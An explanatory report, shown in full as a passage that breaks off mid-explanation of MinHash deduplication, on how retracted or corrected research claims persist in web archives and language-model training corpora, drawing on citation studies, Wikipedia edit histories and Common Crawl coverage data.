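# Do corrected falsehoods persist in language models trained on uncorrected copies?

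## What is a correction, and how does web text become a model's knowledge?

A large language model is a program that produces text. Most of what it can state about the world comes from its training corpus, the documents its developers trained it on, and most of those documents usually come from the public web. Some of them are wrong. Publishers correct, retract or remove them, but by then other people have often copied them. These stale copies, which keep the old text, remain on mirror sites, in university repositories and in web archives. A model trained on stale copies may go on repeating a claim that the publisher withdrew years ago. How often that happens depends on what publishers do when they correct something and how developers turn web pages into a trained model.

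### What a correction leaves readable

A journal publishes a correction notice for an error that does not invalidate the whole paper. Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals for journals* calls the notice a "corrigendum" if the author made the mistake and an "erratum" if the journal did, and has the notice and the article link to each other. *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets fuller minimum standards for medical journals, under which the journal also posts a new version of the article, archives all earlier versions and marks them as out of date. The journal therefore deliberately keeps the uncorrected text, either open to readers or available on request.

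A journal can publish an expression of concern when an editor has credible doubts about a paper but too little information to choose between a correction and a retraction. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on such decisions, issued separate guidance on these notices in 2025. As Retraction Watch reported in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the case can end with no change to the paper, with a correction or retraction, or with the doubts unresolved, and the notice can stay up permanently. COPE's criteria for issuing a notice, according to Science Editor, include a policy breach that can't be fixed, such as data that were available at publication but no longer are. Publishers generally leave the article's title and PDF unchanged, according to *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*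 (2024), a set of recommended practices from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO).

A retraction is the formal withdrawal of a published paper, though the full text usually stays available. NISO recommends that the publisher put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, watermark the PDF, add the retraction date to its pages and link the paper to a free-to-read notice. These recommendations are voluntary, and practice varies. Some publishers hide the web-page version of a retracted article but leave the PDF online. If an honest error changed a paper's main result but the underlying science still looks valid, ICMJE also allows a journal to retract the paper and publish a corrected version in its place.

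Copies of a paper can exist outside the publisher's site. NISO suggests that publishers consider telling preprint servers and university repositories about a retraction, but acknowledges that a publisher may not always know where related content is hosted. Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before or alongside journal publication. They can add a corrected version or a withdrawal notice there, but arXiv's policy is to keep all previous versions accessible with their original dates, according to *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017).

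A takedown goes further and removes a page, file or dataset from where it was published. Journals do this rarely, for reasons such as a court order, a breach of privacy or a danger to health. Under NISO's scheme, the journal then removes the abstract and main text but keeps the title, author list and other catalogue data. Elsewhere on the web, a takedown may leave only an error message.

Publishers also make silent edits, changing the text without a notice. *Academ-AI* (2024) documents several, which it calls "stealth corrections". In one, the words "Regenerate response", a ChatGPT button label, disappeared from a published article between July and September 2023, and the journal issued no formal correction. In another, the publisher added a line about "minor changes" without specifying them. Those edits removed an embarrassing phrase and did not change the findings, but a journal could replace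 a wrong number in the same way, and the reader of an older copy would have no notice to find.

### False, retracted and superseded claims

A retraction does not by itself mean that a paper's claims are false, because journals retract papers for many reasons that have no bearing on whether the claims are true. Cambridge University Press retracts papers for substantial plagiarism, though a plagiarised finding may be sound. It may also retract an article that it mistakenly published twice. COPE's newer grounds for retraction include unverifiable authorship, fake peer reviewers and undisclosed use of AI. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that when a journal retracts hundreds of papers at once over organised fraud, authors who had no part in it can have their papers retracted too.

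Even a retraction over bad data does not necessarily show that the claim is false. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, quotes the retraction notice for a well-known paper on superconductivity near room temperature. The stated reason is that the paper did not accurately describe the origin of its materials, the measurements or the data processing. This removes the reason to believe the result but does not disprove it.

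False claims also remain in papers that no one has retracted. ICMJE accepts that an editor may reasonably leave an error uncorrected in an old paper, for example one more than ten years old, if the authors or the data are unavailable.

A superseded claim was reasonable when it was published, but better evidence later replaced it. ICMJE says that "evolving science and methods are not errors" and should be addressed in a letter or a new publication. So a superseded claim normally gets no notice, and nothing on the old page shows a reader, or a program that collects pages, that the claim is out of date.

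What a test of a language model can show depends on this distinction. Thelwall asked models whether particular articles had been retracted, which is a question about a paper's status. A model could fail this test and still give the right answer about the science, perhaps because many later papers in its training corpus contradict the retracted one. It could also pass, then repeat the discredited finding when someone asks about the subject without naming the paper. A model that recommends last decade's treatment has an updating problem, which even a well-marked retraction notice would not have fixed.

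### From web page to trained model

Few developers of leading models describe their data closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists the lack of public information about how developers build these systems as one of the main gaps in the evidence. Researchers can see more of the process in fully open models. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. They are much smaller than the leading commercial models, and other companies may well filter their data differently, but the broad order of the stages is common to the field.

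The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Some companies run their own, such as OpenAI, which names its crawler, GPTBot, in the summary of training content it published for GPT-6 Astra under the EU's AI Act. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose free archive goes back to 2008 and is released in dated batches called crawl snapshots. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) describes the archive as large but far from complete, because the crawler prioritizes domains that many other sites link to and a growing number of publishers, including the *New York Times*, block it from most or all of their pages. Blocking the crawler keeps a publisher's corrected pages out of the archive, but the crawler can still collect copies from other sites.

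Ettinger and colleagues used 104 web snapshots, the last from the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the readable text and discarded the HTML code around it. NISO asks publishers to record a retraction in both the page's hidden metadata and its visible title. Extraction removes metadata that appears only in the code, but it is more likely to keep the word "RETRACTED:" in a visible headline.

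Filtering came next. The team dropped spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, text with too many symbols or too much repetition, and anything not in English. That removed 84.6% of the documents. None of the filters they describe checks whether a claim is still considered correct. The team then removed identical and nearly identical documents, a step called deduplication, which cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Finally, they scored each document for quality with a classifier trained on instruction data, chat transcripts and plain-language explanations as examples of good text. A fluent page can score well even if it contains a false claim, and the team repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times in the corpus.

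The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 76% came from Common Crawl and 14% from a separate collection of academic PDFs.

Training on this mix (developers call it pre-training) consists of predicting the next token, over and over. The model reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program compares this with the token that did follow and nudges the parameters so that the real one becomes a little more probable. In symbols, for a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training lowers the quantity

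−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)],

which is small when the model gave high probability to what the text actually contained. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. A page that reports a finding and a page that reports its retraction both count simply as text to predict, and the one that turns up more often has more chances to move the parameters.

Later tuning changes how a model uses what it has learned. Ettinger and colleagues first trained their model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, including questions and answers generated from Wikipedia and Reddit. They then moved to post-training, in which the model imitates examples of good responses, and after that a reinforcement procedure rewards it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Some released models run only on the developer's servers. Others are open-weight, meaning that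 anyone can download the parameters and run the model offline. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so an error in the model stays in all of them.

### Closed-book answers, retrieval and the cutoff

A closed-book answer is one that a model gives from its parameters alone, without looking anything up. With retrieval, software around the model fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input, so the answer can draw on a page published that morning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system that combines models with a chat window, web access and other parts. A result about closed-book answers does not carry over to the same model with search switched on. Thelwall likewise limits his findings to open-weight models running locally.

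Developers usually publish a reported cutoff, the date up to which they say the training data run. For GPT-6 Astra it is 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, so the model's closed-book answers cannot draw on a retraction from May 2026. A retraction from well before the cutoff may still be missing. Anthropic gives two dates for its Claude models. It says Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information up to July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only up to January of that year. In a later Anthropic table of three models, the two dates are five months apart for two models and in the same month for the third. Anthropic's help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives just one date per model.

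A single cutoff date can also cover sources of very different ages. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, but Ettinger and colleagues took their copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 and their arXiv papers from a collection that ends in April 2023. If an editor fixed a Wikipedia article in 2024, the March 2023 copy still has the error. Researchers therefore use the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that best matches a model's knowledge. Thelwall allowed for this problem by testing only articles retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before his models' cutoffs.

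### Five links from the publisher to the answer

The question of whether corrected falsehoods persist in models splits into five smaller ones, and researchers can test each separately.

1. Does a stale copy survive? Anyone can look, by searching repositories, mirrors and archives for the old text.
2. Does the stale copy enter the training corpus? In an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, researchers can search for it. With a closed one they have to infer.
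3. Does the correction enter too? It often sits on a different page from the claim, so it can miss a crawl or fail a filter that the claim passed.
4. Which of the two does the model learn? Closed-book questions give some evidence. An experimenter who trains a model on a known mixture of texts can get better evidence.
5. Does the answer show it? A model may have absorbed a correction without producing it when it matters. Thelwall thinks it possible that his models had stored news of retractions in a form that a paper's title and abstract did not bring up.

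A falsehood reaches a user through training only if an uncorrected copy survives, the copy enters the training corpus, the model learns the false version over any competing one, and the model repeats it in an answer. The presence of the correction changes how likely the model is to repeat the falsehood, but doesn't determine whether it will. Retrieval can bypass training, because a search can fetch an uncorrected copy that was never in the corpus.

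In an invented example, a journal publishes a trial in 2019 in which a supplement called velorin halves the length of migraines. Two years later, a reanalysis of the raw data finds no effect and the journal retracts the paper. The publisher marks its own page, but the author's university still offers the unmarked manuscript, and thirty health sites still repeat the result (link 1). In 2024 a crawler saves the manuscript and most of the health sites, which pass the filters because they are ordinary English prose of ordinary length (link 2). The publisher blocks the crawler, so the marked version isn't saved. A filter for short documents removes a librarian's four-line copy of the retraction notice, but one news story about the retraction is kept (link 3). The model is then trained on about thirty texts that assert the benefit and one that denies it. It will probably come to treat "velorin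 shortens migraines" as the likely continuation, though a detailed news story might have a disproportionate influence (link 4). In 2026 a patient asks the model, with search switched off, whether velorin works, and the model replies that it does. If the patient asks instead whether the 2019 trial still stands, the same model might mention the retraction. With search switched on, the reply could depend on whether the software fetched the publisher's page or one of the health sites (link 5).

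## How long do retracted findings keep circulating?

In the invented velorin example, health sites kept repeating a result after the journal had withdrawn it. Researchers have measured how often something similar happens to real papers, mostly by counting citations in later papers.

### Citations after retraction

Authors usually finish a manuscript months before it appears, so a paper published a week after a retraction may cite the retracted work in good faith. Some researchers who count post-retraction citations therefore exclude those from the first month, and others exclude the first six months. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, counted only citations from after the calendar year of the retraction. They searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing the 7,813 retracted papers listed in August 2020 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical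 research. They searched each citing sentence, and the five sentences on either side, for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", and checked the hits by hand. They also counted articles that cited the retraction notice itself. Of 13,252 citing passages, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

That share has hardly changed in thirty years. The 1990s studies that Hsiao and Schneider list found between 2.9% and 7.7%, and most of the studies they list from 2016 to 2021 found less than 7%. *A quantitative and qualitative open citation analysis of retracted articles* (2021), which also counted citations from the year of the retraction, found 2.25% in the humanities.

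Citations to a paper fall after it is retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with unretracted papers from the same journals and years. The retracted papers drew about 1.3 times as many citations as the others in the five years before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the first year after it, and 0.47 times as many in the second. In that second year, they were still cited about twice each on average.

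In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) matched 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted ones that had the same number of citations up to the retraction. The more citations a paper had before retraction, the more citations it lost afterwards. The percentage loss mostly followed the same pattern, though not all the differences between groups were statistically significant. They suggest that people pass on news of a retraction mainly to those who already know the finding, so news about an obscure paper doesn't spread far.

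The timing of a notice may also matter. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint on 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Citations peaked roughly four to five years after publication and then declined at a similar pace, whether or not the journal had issued a notice. The notices came five years after publication on average, when citations would have been falling anyway. Only 23 of the 172 papers were retracted, so this is weak evidence about retraction itself.

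Each retracted paper tends to be cited less over time, but the total number of references to retracted work keeps growing. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer counted 688 references to already retracted work in articles published in 2005 and 15,339 in articles published in 2024. The number of articles grew less than threefold over the same period. There is also far more retracted work to cite, so the increase need not mean that authors have become more careless. Mohasel Arjomandi counts a record 13,210 papers with a first retraction notice in 2023.

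The citations are also unevenly spread. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Of these, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction, and the median number was one. One paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations.

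### A falsified trial and a notorious one

In 2005 a paper in respiratory medicine reported that omega-3 fatty acids reduced signs of inflammation in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The journal retracted it in 2008 because the trial data were falsified. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a team led by Jodi Schneider followed the paper's citations until 2019. They found 148 papers that cited it directly and 2,542 that cited one of those 148. The team could read the relevant passage for 112 of the direct citations made after the retraction, and 96% of those did not mention the retraction. Citations rose after 2008, although the paper was only three years old then and might have been gaining readers anyway.

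According to Hsiao and Schneider, the team also studied how the result spread indirectly. They started from 35 post-retraction papers that described the trial's methods or results, and found 161 papers citing those 35. In 23 cases, a paper relied on information from the falsified trial without citing it. Software that checks reference lists against a list of retractions cannot catch these cases, because the retracted paper isn't in the references.

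By contrast, works citing the best-known retracted paper in medicine became more likely to acknowledge its retraction. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38.2% of citing works from 2005 to 2010 documented the partial retraction. From 2011 to 2018, 71.7% documented the partial or full retraction, including 54 of the 61 citing works from 2018.

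Yet *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (2020) found that the number of citations kept rising for two decades, and that many of the later ones discussed the affair in general terms rather than the medical details. A raw count would make this look like the least successful retraction of all. Its notoriety seems to set it apart. Hsiao and Schneider note that other studies of infamous papers also found high rates of acknowledgment, including 47.5% for two retracted papers on Covid-19.

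### Wikipedia's slow repairs

Wikipedia reaches language models more directly than most journals do, since developers often train on a full copy of it. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced 833 retracted papers through the edit histories of 900 English-language articles that cited them, for a total of 1,181 paper-article pairs. They counted a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or put a visible warning in the article's text. A notice in the reference list alone did not count, because many readers never look there.

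| How the citation first appeared | Number | Share of all 1,181 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the retraction | 608 | 51.5% |
| After the retraction, with no warning in the text | 237 | 20.1% |
| With the retraction mentioned in the text | 336 | 28.4% |

Of the 845 citations that started without a warning, editors eventually removed 464 and added a warning to 103. The other 278 (32.9%) were still uncorrected in October 2024. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, counted from the first day the paper was both retracted and cited on the page. By field, it ranged from 228 days in the physical sciences to more than seven years in the life sciences, with the health sciences at about five years.

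The 237 citations that editors added after a retraction are harder to explain, because many publishers clearly mark retracted papers. Shi and colleagues speculate that some editors work from PDFs they downloaded earlier, or copy a reference from another paper without opening the original.

The team used a survival model to estimate how the rate of correction differed between citations with different features. The largest difference was for citations flagged by RetractionBot, a program that adds a notice to the reference list. Their rate of correction was 2.34 times as high after the flag. Corrections also came faster for open-access papers (1.68 times) and for papers that had received more attention on Twitter before the retraction. The number of people who had edited the page made no detectable difference. These are associations, so the bot may not have caused all of the increase linked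 to it.

Heavily cited papers took longer to correct on Wikipedia, which seems to conflict with what Memon and colleagues found in journals, but both can be true. Researchers probably hear when a famous paper in their field is retracted, while a Wikipedia volunteer may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. Shi and colleagues suggest roughly the same explanation for Wikipedia.

The team probably overcounted Wikipedia's corrections, because it detected removals by searching for the retracted paper's title and its DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. If an editor deleted the reference but left the sentence it supported, the team would have counted a correction even though the claim was still on the page.

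### Where the old text stays

The publisher's copy of a retracted paper is usually the best marked. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* found a watermark on 93.5% of 108 retracted radiation oncology papers. Copies in university repositories, on preprint servers and on authors' own websites are usually less well marked, and crawlers can reach them if the site allows it.

Web crawlers don't collect PDFs stored on a researcher's laptop, but the researcher may draw on them for a new paper years later. Some reference managers now try to flag retracted papers. Zotero, a popular one, has a tool that adds retraction status to a user's library, Schneider told the Illinois News Bureau.

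Earlier research that Shi and colleagues summarise found that retracted papers often get more online attention than comparable papers, and that this attention has often run out by the time the journal retracts them. News stories therefore describe the finding as it stood at publication, and they stay that way unless the outlet amends them.

Reviews may be the most important of these places, because they repeat a finding in a new paper that has not itself been retracted. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, searched for systematic reviews that had included any of 1,330 retracted clinical trials in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. They found 847 such reviews. Most had not been corrected by their authors, and 324 (38.3%) were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted.

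Xu and colleagues then recalculated the reviews' results without the retracted trials. One review from 2006 had pooled 19 trials of two drugs against nausea and found nausea 36% more likely with droperidol than with granisetron. Sixteen of those trials were later retracted, and the remaining three show no clear difference. Xu and colleagues also found 157 clinical guidelines that drew on the 68 reviews whose conclusions changed most. A guideline may make a recommendation without naming the trial behind it, so a reader has to go back through the review to discover the retraction.

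### Databases that disagree

Writers who check whether a paper has been retracted often rely on databases, which do not fully agree. Mohasel Arjomandi compared PubMed with the 30 October 2026 copy of the Retraction Watch database, the most widely used list. Among the listed papers that have a PubMed number, PubMed flagged 88.8% as retracted. PubMed also flagged 3,205 papers that were missing from the list. Three quarters of these had notices from 2024 or later, which suggests that much of the gap is due to delay. OpenAlex did better in Gracia's smaller sample, flagging 392 of 397 papers.

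Records marked as retracted can also be wrong or incomplete. When Hsiao and Schneider downloaded PubMed's retracted papers, four of the entries were retraction notices, and 47 papers had no retraction year.

Even a correct retraction flag can get lost when records move between programs. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article described exporting the records of 47 retracted papers in one batch from Web of Science, a large commercial index. The publisher had clearly marked its pages and PDFs, but the exported file showed the retractions only as "Retracted Article" in the article-type field, and the commenter's reference manager raised no alert. This is one person's experience, but the preprint team replied that they had seen a related problem, with indexes missing notes of concern that two publishers had posted on article pages.

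Authors can still find out whether a paper has been retracted, and most database flags are correct. The disagreement between databases is small compared with the 95% of later citations that do not mention the retraction, so database errors can explain only part of the omission. Many authors probably never check, or checked once before the retraction and had no reason to look again.

### Are the later citations harmless?

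These counts may exaggerate the damage, since some people cite papers to criticise them, as the Wakefield case shows. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, tested this by reading 238 documents that cited papers retracted in 2014. The vast majority cited them positively, even when the papers had been retracted for fabricated data. But the citing documents appeared between January 2015 and March 2016, so some researchers may have finished writing before they could have known about the retractions.

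*Retracted publications and their citation in dental literature* excluded citations from the year of the retraction and the year after to allow for that delay. Of the remaining 530 citations, 475 (89.6%) presented the data as reliable without acknowledging the retraction. So criticism accounts for few of the later citations, at least in fields without a famous scandal.

A better version of the reply is that most later citations are trivial. Hsiao and Schneider's data support this, since 79% of the citing papers mentioned the retracted work only once, usually in the introduction or discussion and seldom in the methods section. An author who cites a bad trial in a list of background studies hasn't built an experiment on it. That is reassuring for science but less so for a language model, because training gives a passing mention the same weight as a sentence the argument depends on.

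Some retracted findings are correct. Gracia tallied the reasons Retraction Watch lists for 12,651 retracted papers, each of which can have several. Errors or unreliable results were listed for 27% of the papers, and paper mills (businesses that produce papers for sale) or manipulated peer review for 22%. Plagiarism was listed for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%.

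Xu and colleagues tested this more directly, at least for medicine, by removing retracted trials from meta-analyses. About 79% of the pooled results kept both their direction and their statistical significance. Significance changed in 16.0% of the meta-analyses and direction in 8.4%. The wider conclusion therefore often survives, but this doesn't show that the retracted trials were right. In a typical meta-analysis only one trial in six was retracted, so the others could produce the same result whatever that one had found. In 5% of the meta-analyses every trial was retracted, leaving no results to pool.

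A test of whether falsehoods persist therefore has to start with claims that later evidence contradicts, and a list of retracted papers alone does not identify those claims.

### What a corpus built from this web would contain

By a rough estimate from Hsiao and Schneider's averages, about one in 80 papers that cite a retracted biomedical paper mentions the retraction. On average, a retracted paper received about 12.9 citations before the year of its retraction, 2.7 during that year and 6.2 afterwards, or roughly 22 in all. About 4.5% of the later citing papers, or 0.3 per retracted paper, acknowledged the retraction. The estimate assumes that no citing paper acknowledged it during the retraction year.

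This imbalance is mainly due to timing, not careless authors. Even if every author after the retraction year had mentioned the retraction, more than two thirds of the citing papers would still present the work as sound, because they were published too early to mention it.

The estimate is crude because not every citing paper states the finding, and a few heavily cited papers raise the averages. A training corpus also contains other kinds of text, such as the retraction notice, the marked original, news stories and Wikipedia articles. Developers filter all of it, which may remove warnings. Gracia checked 3,001 papers in one corpus of academic text and found a reference section in only three, so a warning that appears only in a reference list would usually be lost.

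For most retracted findings, a corpus drawn from the web probably contains many texts that repeat the claim and very few that mention its retraction. Notorious cases are probably exceptions. If models learn facts roughly in proportion to how often they appear in the training data, they should be able to report that *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper, but be much less accurate about a typical retracted paper, which has seven citations (the median) and never made the news.

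## How do uncorrected copies get into training data after the original is fixed?

A publisher that corrects a web page changes only the copy on its own server. Crawlers may have captured the old text years earlier, and developers can still train models on those captures. A crawler must revisit the page to capture the corrected text. Even then, the developer's deduplication software may treat the two versions as duplicates and delete either one.

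### How Common Crawl chooses its pages

Common Crawl has released more than 90 snapshots since 2013, each covering two to three billion web addresses. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work at Common Crawl, describe how it decides what to fetch in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. For each snapshot, the crawler takes a list of addresses from its database and ranks them by harmonic centrality, which is high for a site that many others can reach by following only a few links. The operators also limit the number of addresses for each host (a named server such as www.example.org). Since summer 2021 the limit has been 150,000 addresses per host and 25 million per domain, according to *ClueWeb22* (2022), which describes a rival collection of web pages.

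A large journal publisher can have far more pages than a snapshot's quota for one host. If the publisher keeps three million articles on one host, a snapshot can include at most one in twenty of them. A retraction notice on its own page counts toward the same quota as the article.

The crawler therefore returns to most sites every month, but to few of the same pages. *ClueWeb22* reports that of the 37.2 million domains with successful captures in the July 2022 snapshot, 31.5 million appeared again in August. Of the 3.1 billion pages in the July snapshot, only 104.3 million (3.4%) did. Snapshots further apart also share little. In *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?*, Thompson and Tong (2018) report an overlap of 7% of addresses and 0.8% of page contents between April 2014 and April 2017. In *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using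 Common Crawl*, Thompson (2024) reports an overlap below 0.4% between two snapshots from 2019 and 2023. These figures don't form a trend, because the crawler's rules changed over the years.

The 2022 comparison gives a rough idea of how long the crawler might take to capture a correction. If a captured page had a 3.4% chance of being captured again in each later month, half of all captured pages would still not have been recaptured after 20 months. The actual delay varies a lot, because the crawler doesn't pick pages at random and probably returns sooner to well-linked ones.

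Common Crawl eventually revisits many pages. Its June 2026 snapshot has 2.10 billion pages, 479 million of them at addresses it had never visited before, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The other 77% were return visits, though some may have come after a gap of years. The share of return visits was 69% the month before, based on figures in Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

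The German Academic Web, a smaller archive, crawls German university sites about twice a year. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris and Paris, 2026) estimates that one crawl reaches about 46% of the pages it could in principle collect. If each crawl picked its 46% at random, 29% of corrected pages would still be missing after two crawls, about a year after the correction.

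Paris and colleagues fitted a model that splits the web into a permanent core, which every crawl captures, and a changing remainder. The core made up about 40% of domains for Common Crawl and about 6% of pages for the German archive. The comparison is loose because the two crawlers work differently, but it fits the 2022 figures. A crawler can visit a publisher's site in every snapshot and still miss a page that changed.

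### Old snapshots stay in use

When a crawler revisits a corrected page, it saves the new text in a new snapshot and leaves the old capture in place. Apart from occasional removals, as when Common Crawl took out *New York Times* articles over copyright, developers can still download the old snapshots, and they often combine many of them to get more text.

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes two corpora of this kind. The first, RedPajama-V1, imitates the training data of Meta's LLaMA model. Its web text comes from five snapshots, dated from July 2019 to early 2023, and from C4, an older corpus that another team made from the April 2019 snapshot. If a publisher corrected a page in mid-2021, the old text could appear in RedPajama-V1 up to four times, from C4 and the snapshots of 2019, 2020 and early 2021, while the corrected text could appear at most twice. Few pages are in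 every snapshot, so most real counts would be lower. Much of the record is older than the correction, which tilts the counts towards the old text, as it does with citations to retracted papers.

The second corpus, RedPajama-V2, goes back further, with 84 snapshots from 2014 to April 2023. Thompson and Tong estimate that about 35% of the captures in the oldest snapshot, from April 2014, were repeat fetches of an address already in that snapshot. By April 2017 Common Crawl had cut that share to about 1%.

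Developers also reuse finished corpora. The first OLMo model, a predecessor of Olmo 3, came out in 2024, and its training data included C4, whose pages had been collected five years earlier. C4 would not include any corrections made to those pages in the meantime.

### Which version of Wikipedia a model knows best

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) provides an early measurement of how this affects models. It introduces the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to estimate it without seeing the training data.

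Wikipedia suits this purpose because it keeps every past version of every article. The team took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited English articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the first 512 tokens of every version.

Their measure was perplexity, which is calculated from the quantity that training lowers, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of a text's tokens. If that sum is L for a text of T tokens,

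perplexity = exp(L / T).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data has lower perplexity. If a model was trained many times on the 2019 version of an article and once on the 2023 version, the 2019 wording should have the lower perplexity.

For each month, the team dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores and averaged the rest, then rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1. They took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff. The low point was often broad, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

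They checked the method on *New York Times* articles, which the newspaper rarely changes after publication. As expected, models whose web data ended in early 2020 were worse at predicting articles published after that date.

To explain the Wikipedia results, the team also indexed and searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data. For each article, they retrieved the ten closest matches, kept those that differed from some version of the article by less than 20% of their characters, and assigned each match to the month whose version it most resembled.

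| Model | Wikipedia in its training data | Versions it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | Full copy from March 2020, repeated three times, plus web copies | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | None from wikipedia.org; copies on other sites | Around January 2020 |
| LLaMA | Full copy from August 2022, plus web copies | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | Full copy from March 2023, plus web copies | Mid-2019 |

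RedPajama's developers included a full copy of Wikipedia that was nearly up to date when they built the corpus. Yet over 80% of the Wikipedia documents that Cheng and colleagues found in RedPajama were versions from before 2023. The full copy contained each article once, while the web snapshots contained older versions, often several times over. Weber and colleagues report that the full copy supplied only about 2% of RedPajama-V1's 1.2 trillion tokens, so the older versions in the web text could easily outnumber it.

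FalconRW is closer to the case of a retracted paper on a mirror site. Its developers excluded every wikipedia.org page because they planned to add a clean copy later. The model still learned Wikipedia's wording from around January 2020, through sites that had copied the articles. An editor who fixed a Wikipedia article after that could not fix those copies.

A comparison of two versions of Pythia supports the view that the number of copies matters. One was trained on the ordinary corpus, which had three deliberate repeats of the March 2020 Wikipedia, the most recent version. The other was trained on a deduplicated corpus, and it had an earlier effective cutoff and no sharp low point. Removing the repeats had given old web copies more influence on the model.

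The result held across model sizes, from under one billion parameters to 65 billion, and with as few as 100 articles. But the rescaling hides how large the difference between the best and worst months was. Perplexity measures familiarity with wording, and correcting one sentence hardly changes the score of a 512-token passage, so a model that matches the Wikipedia of mid-2019 might still know many facts from 2022. The ten-match limit probably undercounts the most widely copied articles, and heavily edited articles are unusual.

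The models are also old, all dating from 2021 to 2024. The team left commercial models out of its main results because it couldn't check their answers against their training data. Some developers now deduplicate much more thoroughly, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, so RedPajama's proportions may not apply to their models.

### The same text, crawl after crawl

RedPajama's old Wikipedia articles came from old snapshots and from new snapshots of pages that still showed old text. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026), a corpus released in October 2026, helps to show how common the second case is. It draws on 26 crawls of the German Academic Web from October 2012 to June 2025. Identical texts are merged into one record, which lists every crawl and address where the text appeared.

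Of the 111 million different web-page texts, 32% appeared in at least two crawls. Of the 10.6 million PDF texts, 58% did, and 68,001 appeared in all 26 crawls. Most of the text in the latest crawl, from June 2025, had been captured before. New texts made up only 8.3% of the PDF tokens and 40.5% of the web-page tokens.

Most academic papers circulate as PDFs, which people rarely edit once they are online. Most documents never need correcting, but if a journal retracts a paper and nobody replaces the PDF on the author's university page, each new crawl can collect the unmarked text again and give it a new date. Idahl and colleagues' figures may be too high or too low for papers, because the crawl's operators stopped visiting some university repositories, where many manuscripts are stored.

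On 3 August 2026 the team also tried to download a sample of the corpus's original pages and files from the web. They succeeded with 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs. For documents from the February 2013 crawl, the figures were 19% and 18%. Some downloads failed because sites now block automated downloads, but many pages no longer existed. A university can delete a page that contains an error, or lose it in a redesign, and the text then remains in the archive with no corrected version at the old address.

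RefinedGAW shows what a crawler collects, but nobody has yet reported training a model on it. The team publishes an index without the texts, mainly because European copyright rules on sharing such collections are unsettled.

### What deduplication does to a retraction banner

Developers remove duplicates from training data because repeated text wastes computing time and makes models more likely to memorise passages. The most common method for finding near-duplicates is MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them word by word.

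The software first cuts each document into short overlapping sequences, for example every run of five consecutive words. The overlap s of two documents is the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Identical documents have s = 1, and documents with no sequence in common have s = 0.

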